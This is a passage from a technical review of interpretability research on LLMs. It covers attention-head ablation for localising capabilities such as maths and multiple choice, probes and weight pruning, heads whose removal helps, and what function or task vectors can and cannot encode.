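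On all four of these benchmarks, the model also chooses between given answers, whereas on the four target tasks it writes its own. A head that the model needs for any long written answer could therefore look specific to code or rhyming. The evidence is stronger for the maths heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, disabling the heads found on GSM8K also lowered accuracy by 60.2 points on Arithmetic, a set of bare sums that needs no written working. Disabling the heads found on Arithmetic lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 37.2 points.

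This transfer fails in the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B. Removing its GSM8K heads cut its GSM8K score from 32.9% to 10.1% but its Arithmetic score only from 51.7% to 49.7%, and the two benchmarks share none of their top five heads. Although both benchmarks test "mathematics", they seem to depend on different heads in this model.

Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models localise capabilities more strongly, because they lose more percentage points of accuracy when the same number of heads is removed. The maths results don't support this well, since a model that starts at 33% has fewer points to lose than one that starts at 79%. As a share of original accuracy on GSM8K, the smaller Llama models lost more: 69% in the 1-billion-parameter model, 62% in the 3-billion one and 52% in the 8-billion one. Among the Qwen models, the middle one lost 73% and the other two about half. Removing five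 heads also takes away a larger share of a small model's heads.

### How many heads matter

Five is a deliberate overestimate, to allow for noise in the search. In Llama-3.1-8B, L15H13 (head 13 in layer 15) and L16H21 account for most of the effect on maths. Removing only these two lowers the GSM8K score by 35 points. Nikankin and colleagues had already found the same two heads by studying how the model does arithmetic. L16H21 tends to attend to the first number in a sum and L15H13 to the second. Both heads may therefore be essential because they fetch the numbers, while other components do the calculation.

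The pair also shows that the heads' effects are only approximately additive. Removing L15H13, the first head on the compressed-sensing list, lowered the score by 28.1 points. The single-pass search ranked L16H21 above it, so removing L16H21 alone should lower the score by at least about as much. If the effects added up, removing both would lower the score by about 56 points, but the actual drop is 35. This makes sense because once the model gets a problem wrong for lack of one number, lacking another can't lower its score on that problem further. The regression can still find both heads because it only has to rank them, not predict the total drop.

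Bair and colleagues also compared their method with ProxySPEX, which estimates interactions between heads. ProxySPEX used 500 evaluations on three layers and found heads worth 41.9 points on GSM8K. Their simpler search used 300 evaluations on the whole model and found heads worth 41.1. Ignoring interactions seems to have made little difference for maths.

Redundant heads are a more serious problem. If two heads back each other up, removing only one may not hurt performance, and only an evaluation that removes both can reveal them. With 100 evaluations that each remove 2% of heads, a given pair has about a 4% chance of being removed together at least once. The method is therefore good at finding heads with a large individual effect, but it rarely finds pairs that can stand in for each other.

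The rest of each list is not very stable. With 100 evaluations, the maths search found on average half of the single-pass search's top two heads and a third of its top five. For code, swearing and rhyming in Llama-3.1-8B, the greedy search, the single-pass search and both versions of compressed sensing agree on exactly one head per task.

### Universal heads

A search that measures only maths accuracy will also return heads that the model needs for almost everything. Bair and colleagues call these *universal heads* and found them in five of the six models, nearly all in the first two layers. The effects of removing each of the three in Llama-3.1-8B were as follows, in percentage points:

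| Head removed | GSM8K | Arithmetic | MBPP | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0H31 | −9.1 | −2.6 | −25.6 | −3.5 | −4.4 | −12.5 | −0.9 |
| L1H29 | −77.3 | −85.3 | −58.4 | −32.4 | −44.8 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| L1H31 | −77.2 | −85.3 | −13.6 | −32.8 | −0.2 | −16.7 | +0.8 |

Without L1H29, the model stops producing sensible answers. On GSM8K, it often repeats one sentence of its working, and on MBPP it writes a function that tests for prime numbers regardless of the question. L0H31 attends overwhelmingly to the marker at the start of the text. Heads often attend there when no other token is useful to them, and Bair and colleagues suggest that L0H31 may help set up this pattern.

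"Universal" is a slight exaggeration, because removing L1H29 barely affected swearing or rhyming. More importantly, Bair and colleagues filtered out the universal heads before reporting the task-specific results, so the small losses on unrelated benchmarks are partly a result of that selection. The results show that removing some heads damages a capability fairly specifically, but not that the heads a capability depends on are mostly specific to it.

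### Necessary but not sufficient

In preliminary experiments, Bair and colleagues kept the task-specific heads and removed most of the others, and the model did poorly. They conclude that the heads are necessary for the task but not sufficient, and that much of the essential processing happens elsewhere.

Without its five maths heads, Llama-3.1-8B still solved 38% of the GSM8K problems, so the heads are necessary for about half of its performance, not for maths as a whole. Keeping only a handful of heads is a very demanding test of sufficiency. Almost any small set would fail it, because the test also removes the heads that the model needs to read the question. The lay summary of *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* claims that five heads can be "responsible for a model's ability to do math", which is stronger than either test supports.

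A weaker kind of sufficiency does seem possible. *Heads up! Large Language Models Can Perform Tasks Without Your Instruction* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that switching off some heads and keeping others can make a model perform a particular task without any instruction. The paper calls the heads that are kept a functional pathway. Such a group can be enough to select the task, while the MLPs and the rest of the pathway carry it out. That requires much less of the group than doing the task with five heads.

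Knowing which heads are necessary can be useful even without a full account of the capability. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) set out to reduce the computation that the small model Qwen3-1.7B needs for long texts. They used activation patching to find the heads that the model needs to retrieve details from far back. Those heads kept full attention, while the others were switched to a form of attention that uses less computation by compressing earlier text into a summary of fixed size. After retraining, a model with seven converted heads for every full-attention head matched the long-text performance of a design that converts whole layers, with three converted layers for every full-attention layer. This shows that activation patching picked out heads worth protecting, but because the model was retrained, it doesn't show that the other heads were unimportant in the original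 model.

### Knowledge or multiple choice?

The clearest example of a head that seems to serve one capability is L0H14 in Llama-3.2-3B. Bair and colleagues came across it while looking for heads behind WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Removing this one head had the following effects:

| Benchmark | Intact model (%) | Without L0H14 (%) |
|---|---|---|
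| MMLU | 60.4 | 23.7 |
| WMDP biology | 64.5 | 23.4 |
| WMDP chemistry | 45.1 | 24.8 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 40.7 | 25.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 46.4 | 46.8 |
| HellaSwag | 70.5 | 69.0 |
| BoolQ | 78.4 | 73.0 |
| GSM8K | 65.7 | 64.4 |

Without head L0H14, the model's MMLU score fell by 36.7 points and its GSM8K score by 1.3. The first four benchmarks all test specialised knowledge, and without the head the model does no better on them than guessing among four options. By the usual definition, L0H14 is a capability head for knowledge.

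ARC-Challenge doesn't fit this reading. It also asks factual questions with a few possible answers, yet removing the head made no difference to it, probably because the two benchmarks present and score the answers differently. In MMLU, the model usually sees all the options, labelled A to D, and has to produce a letter. Borchmann (2024) points out in *In Case You Missed It* that researchers have often tested ARC by showing the model only the question, calculating the probability it assigns to the text of each answer, and counting the most probable as its choice. Tested this way, the model never sees a list of options or has to produce a letter.

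The two methods give very different scores for the same questions. Borchmann measured 54.1% for Mistral 7B on ARC-Challenge with the options hidden and 74.6% with them shown. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) reports a similar gap for that model, from 50.1% to 72.4%. In Bair's study, the intact 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 46.4% and the intact 8-billion one scored 55.2%, which look like results with the options hidden.

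Removing L1H31, a universal head in the larger Llama, lowered its ARC-Challenge score by 32.8 points but barely affected the lettered tests: MMLU fell by only 0.2 points and WMDP didn't change. Removing a head in another model had the reverse effect. This strongly suggests that the two kinds of test rely on different ways of answering.

L0H14 therefore seems to serve the multiple-choice format rather than knowledge. Its position in the first layer supports this, because a head there receives little more than the individual tokens and so can hardly be looking up facts about chemistry. It could be doing something more basic, such as helping the model link each letter to its option. Bair and colleagues also suspect that smaller models have heads for the format of a test, although they call L0H14 a "knowledge-based multiple-choice" head.

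It is still unclear whether L0H14 serves the answer format, because ARC covers school science while MMLU and WMDP go well beyond it. Testing the same MMLU questions with and without answer letters, first with the head intact and then with it removed, would settle this. If L0H14 serves the format, removing it should do little harm when the prompt has no letters.

Other studies have found heads in later layers that choose the letter:

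- *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) describes "Correct Letter" heads in DeepMind's model Chinchilla. They seem to identify the right option partly by its position in the list and partly by its label.
- *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) reports that between one and four of the 32 heads in a layer noticeably affect the scores of the answer letters, and that some heads favour particular letters.
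- *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) finds heads that attend to the line break after the correct option. Setting all of these "select-and-copy" heads to zero in Llama-3.1-8B reduced multiple-choice accuracy to nearly the level of guessing.

Different methods may explain why the last result seems to conflict with Bair's study, which found no multiple-choice heads in the same model. *Listening to the Wise Few* removed a whole group of heads at once, while Bair's method looks for a few heads with large individual effects. If the select-and-copy heads can replace one another, the regression would miss them. The larger model may depend on multiple-choice heads as much as the smaller one does, but have more of them.

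### Probing heads and removing parameters

Ablation is one of several ways to connect a capability to parts of a model. Zhao and colleagues use probes on heads, while Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, remove individual weights to estimate which abilities a benchmark demands. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (October 2026) looks for heads that hold a model back. The methods differ in what they measure and in whether they test cause and effect:

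| Study | What it selects | What it measures | Causal test of the selected parts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bair and colleagues | Heads | Accuracy lost when the heads' outputs are zero | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues | Heads | How well a head's output distinguishes right answers from wrong ones | No |
| Kim and colleagues | MLP weights | Share of above-chance accuracy lost when the weights are zero | Yes, but the link to a named ability is indirect |
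| *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* | Heads | Accuracy gained when the heads' outputs are zero | Yes |

Zhao and colleagues probed five capabilities: mathematical reasoning, reading comprehension, commonsense reasoning, scientific reasoning, and professional expertise in medicine and law. For most of them, they picked wrong answers at random from the question's other options, but for maths they used plausible but faulty solutions written by GPT-4. In models with at least 7 billion parameters, the best head for each capability was right more than 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

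In Llama-3.1-8B, the lists of the top 16 heads for each of the five capabilities overlapped little. More than half of the heads appeared on only one list, and only three appeared on three lists. The capabilities may use different heads, or the lists may differ because the datasets differ in subject matter, answer length or style of wrong answer. Each capability has its own dataset, apart from professional expertise, which combines two. Testing the maths probes on a second maths dataset would help separate these explanations.

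Selecting training data with the final layer's state instead of the heads' activations lowered LLaMA2-7B's score on MMLU from 51.2% to 49.3%. So the selected heads carry information that helps match training examples to a subject. The comparison doesn't include the same number of randomly chosen heads, which makes it hard to tell whether these particular heads matter or whether most heads in the middle of the model would work as well.

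GSM8K is a maths benchmark, but its problems also require reading, memory and some knowledge of the world. Kim and colleagues wanted to know how much each of these contributes to a model's score. They defined ten abilities, including deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning and recalling details from a passage, and had OpenAI's o4-mini write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. Ten experts matched a sample of the questions to the intended ability 92.2% of the time.

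To find the weights that matter to ability $a$, they estimate how much the model's error $E_a$ on these questions would change if a weight $w$ became zero:

$$I_a(w) \approx \left| w \, \frac{\partial E_a}{\partial w} \right|$$

They set the top 1.024% of MLP weights to zero and run the damaged model on ordinary benchmarks. The *Ability Impact Score* is the share of the model's above-chance performance that disappears:

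$$\text{AIS} = \frac{s - s_a}{s - c}$$

Here $s$ is the intact model's score on a benchmark, $s_a$ is its score without the weights for ability $a$, and $c$ is the score from guessing. On GSM8K, where $c$ is zero, Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.3% intact and 74.2% without the weights for quantitative reasoning, so quantitative reasoning gets a score of (77.3 − 74.2) / 77.3, or about 0.04. Removing the weights for recalling details from a passage did slightly more damage, and removing those for factual knowledge or for understanding how things in a text relate to each other did the most.

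This result is more likely to mean that the weights do not isolate quantitative reasoning than that the ability matters only moderately to a maths benchmark. Removing the same "quantitative" weights lowered the model's score on NQ-Open, a benchmark of open factual questions, from 17.9% to 13.6%, an impact score of 0.24, which is six times the one for maths. The low starting score inflates the ratio, but the factual score also fell by more percentage points than the maths score. All ten question sets used for the selection also consist of questions with four options. As with L0H14, this makes the selection ambiguous, because weights that help the model handle multiple choice could rank highly for every ability.

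The profiles also don't agree very closely across models. Kim and colleagues compared the profiles of Llama, Mistral and Qwen on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and found an average of 0.64. They take values above 0.5 as a sign of broad consistency. But their formula gives a higher similarity, about 0.69, for a benchmark that draws equally on all ten abilities and one that draws equally on only five.

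The broader finding, that most benchmarks draw on several abilities, is plausible and agrees with the evidence from heads. The individual scores are better read as the effects of removing particular sets of weights than as a breakdown of the abilities GSM8K requires. Kim and colleagues removed only MLP weights because, when they also removed attention weights, accuracy on GSM8K fell to about 10% and the model's text became repetitive and incoherent.

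### Heads whose removal helps

Some of the impact scores are negative. For example, removing the weights for factual knowledge raised Llama's accuracy on the logic benchmark LogiQA by one or two points. Han and colleagues also report that suppressing heads outside a task's pathway can improve performance on it. The entries of $x$ in Bair's regression can therefore be positive or negative, although a search for capability heads keeps only the entries at the negative end.

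*Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* by Nguyen, Bair and Kolter searches the positive end. The method removes every head in turn, keeps the ten whose removal helps most, and then tries every pair and trio of those ten. For a model with 576 heads, this takes 576 + 45 + 120 = 741 evaluations. The best set then faces questions that played no part in the search:

| Model | Arithmetic | BoolQ | HellaSwag | MBPP |
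|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 70.4 → 83.5 | 82.6 → 84.9 | 75.8 → 77.1 | 50.4 → 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89.5 → 90.9 | 80.2 → 82.4 | 75.0 → 76.7 | 60.4 → 62.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.0 → 74.3 | 78.7 → 81.3 | 71.6 → 73.8 | 47.8 → 53.0 |

Removing at most three heads raised accuracy in all 12 cases. Several gains are small. The MBPP test has 500 problems, so SmolLM3's improvement is eight more correct programs. The 13-point gain on Arithmetic is much too large to be noise.

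Training can keep a head that harms one task if the head helps another, as the paper's simplified model shows. Suppose that task A should ignore an input feature and task B should multiply it by 2, but the model has to use one multiplier for both. The best compromise is 1, which gives each task a squared error of 1. The paper proves that training from very small random weights concentrates each feature in one of the model's three heads. If the shared feature ends up in a head of its own, which happens with probability 4/9, removing that head sets the multiplier to 0. Task A's error then falls to 0, but task B's rises to 4, so the model does worse overall.

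No one has shown that this happens in the real models. The reported gains are for the task that each set of heads was chosen for, so we can't tell from them whether another ability got worse as a result. The heads might have been serving a competing task, as in the theory, or interfering with something as simple as the format of the answer.

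## What one vector can and cannot hold

Adding a function vector to a prompt can make a model perform a task, but this doesn't show what information the vector contains. It might be little more than a list of likely answers. For example, the vector for plurals might only make plural nouns more probable. Researchers have tested this by decoding vectors into words, by adding and subtracting them, and by splitting them into simpler parts. A single vector works quite well for one-word tasks such as antonyms, but much worse for tasks with several steps. There is only weak evidence that a single vector can represent a broad capability such as mathematics.

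### Decoding a vector into words

Todd and colleagues passed function vectors from GPT-J through the model's output layer, as the logit lens does, and listed the most probable words:

| Vector | Top words |
|---|---|
| Antonym | lesser, counterpart, wrong, negate, destroy |
| Capitalise a word | Vanilla, Copy, Adapter, Actor, Container |
| Country to capital | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London, Madrid |
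| English to French | Mostly meaningless fragments |
| Present to past | received, changed, killed, answered, Changed |
| Singular to plural | cards, stocks, helmets, items, phones |

Four of the six vectors decode to the kind of word the task calls for. The antonym vector decodes to words about opposition, perhaps because almost any word can be an antonym.

To find out whether the words explain the effect, Todd and colleagues built new vectors that decode to the same words. Let $D(v)$ be the distribution over words that a vector $v$ decodes to, and let $Q_k$ be the original vector's distribution restricted to its top $k$ words. The rebuilt vector is

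$$\hat{v}_k = \arg\min_v \; \text{CE}(Q_k, D(v))$$

where the cross-entropy CE is smallest when the two distributions match. They then added the rebuilt vectors to zero-shot prompts (accuracy in per cent):

| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 words | Rebuilt from all 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2 | 4.8 | 39.6 |
| Capitalise a word | 70.5 | 5.7 | 51.5 |
| Country to capital | 83.2 | 58.1 | 29.0 |
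| English to French | 44.7 | 4.8 | 42.0 |
| Present to past | 19.7 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Singular to plural | 47.0 | 23.3 | 27.4 |

The rebuilt vectors matched the top 100 words almost perfectly. So for antonyms, a vector can favour all the right words and still have almost no effect. Capitals are a partial exception, probably because a list of capital cities nearly describes the task.

The last column is harder to interpret. A GPT-J vector has only 4,096 entries, so exactly matching its distribution over all 50,000 words would determine its direction almost completely. The rebuilt vectors probably fell short because the match wasn't exact or because their lengths were different. So the experiment shows that the top words are not enough, but the full distribution over words may still capture everything in the vector.

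### Steering without a readable answer

Nadaf compared how well a vector steers a model with how well the logit lens can find the right answer in an ordinary zero-shot run, without the vector. A task counted as decodable if, at some layer, the right token was among the ten most likely in more than 10% of cases. It counted as steerable if accuracy with the vector exceeded 10%. With 12 tasks and six models, there were 72 cases:

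| | Steerable | Not steerable |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | 58 | 3 |
| Not decodable | 10 | 1 |

In Nadaf's results, steering accuracy was usually higher than decoding accuracy, often by a lot. Nadaf reports that this held for every task on every model, which can't be quite right, since three cases were decodable but not steerable: reversing a word on both Mistral models, and flipping a sentence's sentiment on the base Mistral model. Both methods worked in 58 of the 72 cases, and only 10 met the threshold for "steerable but not decodable".

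The gaps between steering accuracy and lens accuracy were largest on Llama-3.1-8B. When the task was naming capitals, steering the base model gave up to 88% accuracy, while the answer could be read with the lens at most 5.6% of the time. When the task was giving a word's first letter, the figures for the instruction-tuned model were 96% and 4.7%. Nadaf concludes that the vectors encode instructions for a computation rather than answers.

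The scoring may explain much of these gaps. At the last of Llama's 32 layers, the logit lens gives the model's own prediction of the next token, so if the model were about to write "Paris", the lens would show "Paris" there. Nadaf also applied the lens to steered runs of the base model. At any layer, the lens showed the right first letter at most 3.5% of the time and the right capital at most 7.8%. The steering scores are probably higher because the lens checks only the next token, while steering is scored as correct if the answer appears anywhere in a short continuation. Scoring steering this way is especially lenient for first letters, because a given letter will often appear by chance.

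In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, by contrast, adding a vector for naming an object's colour raised the lens's accuracy from 1.2% to 91.8%. Nadaf suggests that vectors write answers into the residual stream in Mistral but redirect attention or MLPs in Llama and Gemma. Another possibility is that the Mistral models gave the answer as their first token more often.

Decoding the vectors gives better support for Nadaf's conclusion. Vectors with over 90% accuracy, including those for plurals and past tenses, decoded to meaningless fragments such as "deo" and "aber". They also worked best when Nadaf added them in layers 2–8, which leaves most of the model's layers to compute the answer. Todd's plural vector did decode to plural nouns, but Todd and colleagues built it from the outputs of selected heads, mostly in GPT-J's early-middle layers. Yang's trained vectors likewise decoded to task-related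 words only when made for late layers.

### Adding and subtracting tasks

If a vector contains separable pieces of information, one should be able to recombine them. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". One task is to copy the first item (Italy), another to copy the last (France), and a third to give the capital of the first (Rome). From these three vectors they built one for a fourth task, giving the capital of the last item (Paris):

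$$v_{\text{last-capital}} = v_{\text{last-copy}} + v_{\text{first-capital}} - v_{\text{first-copy}}$$

This would work if each vector were the sum of one part for which item to select and another for what to do with it. Combining the vectors would then give (last + copy) + (first + capital) − (first + copy), which leaves last + capital.

The table compares three ways of getting GPT-J to do each combined task:

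| Task on the last item | Ten examples | Vector from examples | Vector by arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Capitalised first letter | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Company that makes a product | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Capitalise the word | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Past tense | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Plural | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Antonym | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| French translation | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

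The vector made by arithmetic beat prompting with ten examples on three tasks, and beat the vector extracted directly from examples on every task except French. On capitals it scored 0.60, against 0.32 for the ten examples and 0.15 for the direct vector. The direct vector was probably poor because GPT-J has trouble working out the combined task from examples, whereas the vectors used in the arithmetic each come from a simpler task.

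For past tenses and plurals, the model did the combined task about 90% of the time when given examples, but neither vector reached 30%, so both lack something that the examples supply. Vector arithmetic also relies on the "translate" part being the same whichever item the model selects, and the French result of 0.06 suggests that it often isn't. Todd and colleagues think that selecting a word and transforming it may use separate mechanisms. That would explain why the parts can sometimes be recombined, but not why capitals work so much better than French.

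### Features that detect a task and features that execute it

Vector arithmetic requires the experimenter to guess the parts in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* learns them from data. It is a small network that rebuilds an activation $x$ from a large dictionary of directions $d_i$, called features:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, and training pushes most of the strengths $f_i$ to zero, so each activation uses only a few features. Researchers try to interpret a feature by reading the text that activates it most strongly.

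In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) fed task vectors straight into a sparse autoencoder. Most of the resulting features had nothing to do with the task, and the rebuilt vectors had less effect than the originals. A task vector is an average over many prompts, whereas the autoencoder was trained on single activations.

They fixed this with a procedure called task vector cleaning. It starts from the autoencoder's strengths, now written $\theta_i$, adds the vector $v_\theta = \sum_i \theta_i d_i$ to zero-shot prompts, and adjusts the strengths to minimise

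$$-\log p(y \mid x, v_\theta) + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert_1$$

The first term rewards vectors that make the right answer $y$ likely for the input $x$. The second is the Lasso penalty, which removes features that contribute little. Cleaning cut the number of active features by 50–80% and preserved the vector's effect.

Because this procedure optimises for right answers, it could select features that the model doesn't normally use for the task. But the surviving features also respond to ordinary text in ways that make sense. One antonym feature activates on "and" in "hot and cold", just before the second half of the pair. Kharlapenko and colleagues call this a *task-execution feature*. They also found *task-detection features*, which activate once an example of the task is complete. The table shows where each kind is active in few-shot prompts for Gemma 1 2B, as a percentage of its total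 activation:

| Token | Execution features | Detection features |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89.8 | 0.0 |
| Output of an example | 6.5 | 96.8 |
| Input | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Line break | 0.5 | 0.0 |

In the antonym prompt, a detection feature would therefore activate on "cold" and an execution feature on the next arrow. Steering worked best at layer 11 for detection features and layer 12 for execution features. When Kharlapenko and colleagues removed the detection features while holding the attention patterns fixed, the matching execution features became much weaker for most tasks. This suggests that attention heads carry information from the example outputs to the arrow, including a signal that a particular task has just taken place. The link was weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and changing a verb to its "-ing" form.

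Adding a single execution feature usually helped one task without affecting unrelated ones. The translation tasks shared a general feature for translating English into a foreign language, so their vectors needed a second feature to specify which language. A task vector can therefore combine reusable parts, which was the assumption behind the arithmetic.

A short list of features is still far from the whole mechanism. Kharlapenko and colleagues measured how much of a task a set of features $C$ supports when they switch off the rest:

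$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is the model's performance, $M$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is the model with all features turned off. Reaching an average of 0.6 took about 500 nodes, each a feature at one type of token, even though the search covered only layers 10–17 of 18. The vector can start a task with a few features because the rest of the model carries out the task.

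### Tasks that need several vectors

All of these tasks have short answers. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) tested a much wider range in *One Task Vector is not Enough*. They took 3,096 instructions from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions with sample answers, and had two Qwen models write at least 30 examples for each. They then extracted Hendel-style vectors from Llama-3-8B, and another language model marked the answers from 0 to 10 for format and for correctness.

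Average correctness peaked at layer 15, at below 3 out of 10. Format scores were consistently higher, so the vectors were better at producing the right kind of answer than a correct one. They did well at translating a sentence into French and turning "It's crucial to save water" into "Save water". They failed at sorting "Banana, Pen, Shark" by type, and the model repeated the three words in different orders. With examples in the prompt, it labelled each item correctly.

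Tikhonov and colleagues suspected that many real tasks are sequences of subtasks, each with its own vector. To test this, they gave Llama-3-8B descriptions of cars and had it extract the colour, city and model name in a fixed format:

`{"color":"red","city":"Sydney","model":"Cullinan"}`

The usual method replaces one state, at the arrow before the answer. They compared it with replacing the state at each step of the answer with the state from the matching position in an example. Before the colour value, for instance, they inserted the state from the colon that came before "green" in an example about another car. The table gives the average probability of the right next token over 100 descriptions:

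| Next token | No vector | One vector at the arrow | Matching subtask vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| The word "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| The word "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model name | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The single vector had almost no effect, while the subtask vectors helped at every step. The results for the words "color", "city" and "model" are weak evidence, because these words are the same in every example and the inserted state may just contain the next word. The values differ between cars, so copying can't explain why the probability of the right colour rose from 0.02 to 0.61.

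The comparison favours the subtask vectors, since each has to help with only one token. It also tests only the vector that Llama forms at the arrow. A trained vector might do better, as Yang and colleagues found on simpler tasks. But the result fits Xiong's finding that examples alter the model's computation throughout the answer, not just at the position before it.

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found a similar limit even on some tasks with one-token answers. They extracted Hendel's vectors from Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, using up to 32 examples. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, more examples produced better vectors. The two exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three items. The models counted much more accurately with more examples, but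 a vector from 32 examples recovered less than half of that accuracy at every model size. The Qwen3 models had trouble with the same two tasks.

Counting requires keeping a running total. Li and colleagues suggest that the model may never condense this process into one state, or that the state may exist but be unable to restart the process in a new prompt. Either would explain why tasks that involve tracking a state or chaining subtasks relied on more distributed representations. When a task had several independent parts, the effect of a single vector also faded from one part to the next.

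They also trained linear probes to identify the task from the state at each token. The probes succeeded at almost every token in the prompt, but most of those states could not make a model do the task. The states that could were mostly at the colon just before an answer.

### A proof about two-way mappings

The failures described so far were observed in experiments, and a better extraction method might fix some of them. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that task vectors are also limited in principle. They propose that an injected task vector acts like a single example made by combining the real ones. This fits the finding in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* that a prompt's function vector is close to a weighted sum of vectors from its examples, though that paper leaves long and compositional reasoning to future work.

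Their proof concerns a simplified transformer with linear attention, which leaves out the usual step that makes attention weights positive and sum to 1. The model sees pairs of vectors $(x_i, y_i)$ and has to predict the $y$ that goes with a new $x$. In the simplest case, it estimates the rule as a matrix

$$W' \propto \sum_i y_i x_i^\top$$

and answers $W'x$. If there is only one example, blended or not, the sum has one term and $W'$ has rank one. Whatever the input, the answer is then a multiple of the same vector.

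Now suppose the task works in both directions, like switching the case of a letter, where "a" becomes "A" and "B" becomes "b". The matrix has to turn $x$ into $y$ and $y$ back into $x$. A rank-one matrix can do this only if $y = x$ or $y = -x$:

1. Both $x$ and $y$ are outputs of $W'$, so they lie on the same line, and $y = cx$ for some number $c$.
2. Applying $W'$ to $y$ gives $W'(cx) = c\,W'x = c\,y = c^2 x$.
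3. This has to equal $x$, so $c^2 = 1$.

To see whether real models have the same limit, Dong and colleagues gave Llama-7B ten examples of each task:

| Task | One way: examples | Vector | Other way: examples | Vector | Both ways: examples | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| English and Italian | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
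| Verb and "-ing" form | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Singular and plural | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

On letters, the vector did well in either direction separately but scored only 0.55 on the combined task, which the model did perfectly from examples. It usually produced the right letter, but about half the time in the wrong case. Two tasks did not have this problem. The vector scored 0.98 on copying a letter and 0.73 on antonyms, compared with 0.83 on antonyms from examples. Dong and colleagues match these tasks to the two exceptions in the proof, $y = x$ for copying and $y = -x$ for antonyms.

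The experiment is more convincing than its link to the proof. A rank-one matrix can't map 26 lowercase letters to 26 different capitals either, yet the vector did that with 91% accuracy, so Llama must be doing something that the simplified model can't. Also, a language model's vector for "hot" is probably not close to minus its vector for "cold", since words with opposite meanings appear in similar contexts and tend to have similar vectors.

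A simpler explanation is the dummy query. If it is a lowercase letter, the state at the arrow may already contain "change to upper case" instead of "switch the case". A vector taken from that state would work for about half of the new letters. Antonyms and copying would be unaffected because the instruction is the same in both directions. To check this, one could extract separate vectors after lowercase and uppercase dummy letters and test each on both kinds of input.

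Dong and colleagues also injected several vectors, one at every arrow of a few-shot prompt, which worked only slightly better than injecting one. On Llama-13B with four examples, accuracy on two-way tasks was 67.2% with the examples alone, 70.4% with one vector and 72.5% with several.

### A library of capability vectors

Even if one vector can't hold a complex task, a collection of vectors might cover many capabilities. In *ELICIT*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a library of vectors from 20 tasks in five areas: knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, safety and language understanding. For each task, they took ten prompts with 16 examples each and stored the final token's state at every layer. Each prompt gave one entry, for a total of 200 per model. They also recorded which layer worked best for each entry.

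When a new question arrives, a separately trained classifier compares it with the stored prompts. If the best match scores above a threshold, the system adds a stored vector, at double strength, to the question's final token. Otherwise it leaves the model alone. The question needs no examples, so the prompt stays at about 110 tokens instead of the roughly 2,000 that 16 examples take up. The average accuracies over the 20 tasks, in per cent, were:

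| Model | Zero-shot | With the library | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 31.2 | 43.5 | 55.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 43.7 | 53.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 24.6 | 32.7 | 24.7 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 21.7 | 34.5 | 31.3 |

Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 11.4%, although the averages in the table imply a gain of about 12 percentage points. The library recovered at least half of the examples' benefit in the two larger models and did better than the examples in the two smaller ones. Mamba is a recurrent network without attention heads, so a model doesn't need them to form a useful task vector.

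It is less clear that the vectors add much capability. All the tasks are classification or multiple choice, and many zero-shot scores are below chance. Mistral scored 2.8% on the two maths benchmarks, where guessing would give about 15%, so it must often have failed to produce a valid answer. It reached 20.3% with the library, but most of that gain could come from getting the model to choose one of the options. On language understanding, Llama rose from 32.2% to 41.6%, still below the roughly 47% expected from guessing.

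A library with only maths vectors raised Mistral's maths score from 2.6% to 21.3% and left its other scores almost unchanged. The classifier usually applied no vector to the other questions, so this result shows that the classifier is selective but not how a maths vector would affect a history question.

The average score on five tasks outside the library rose by 3 to 7 points on all four models. But accuracy at judging whether a sentence is grammatical fell on every model, from 72.0% to 63.4% on Llama. Adding the vectors to prompts that already contained retrieved examples helped the two small models and slightly hurt the two large ones.

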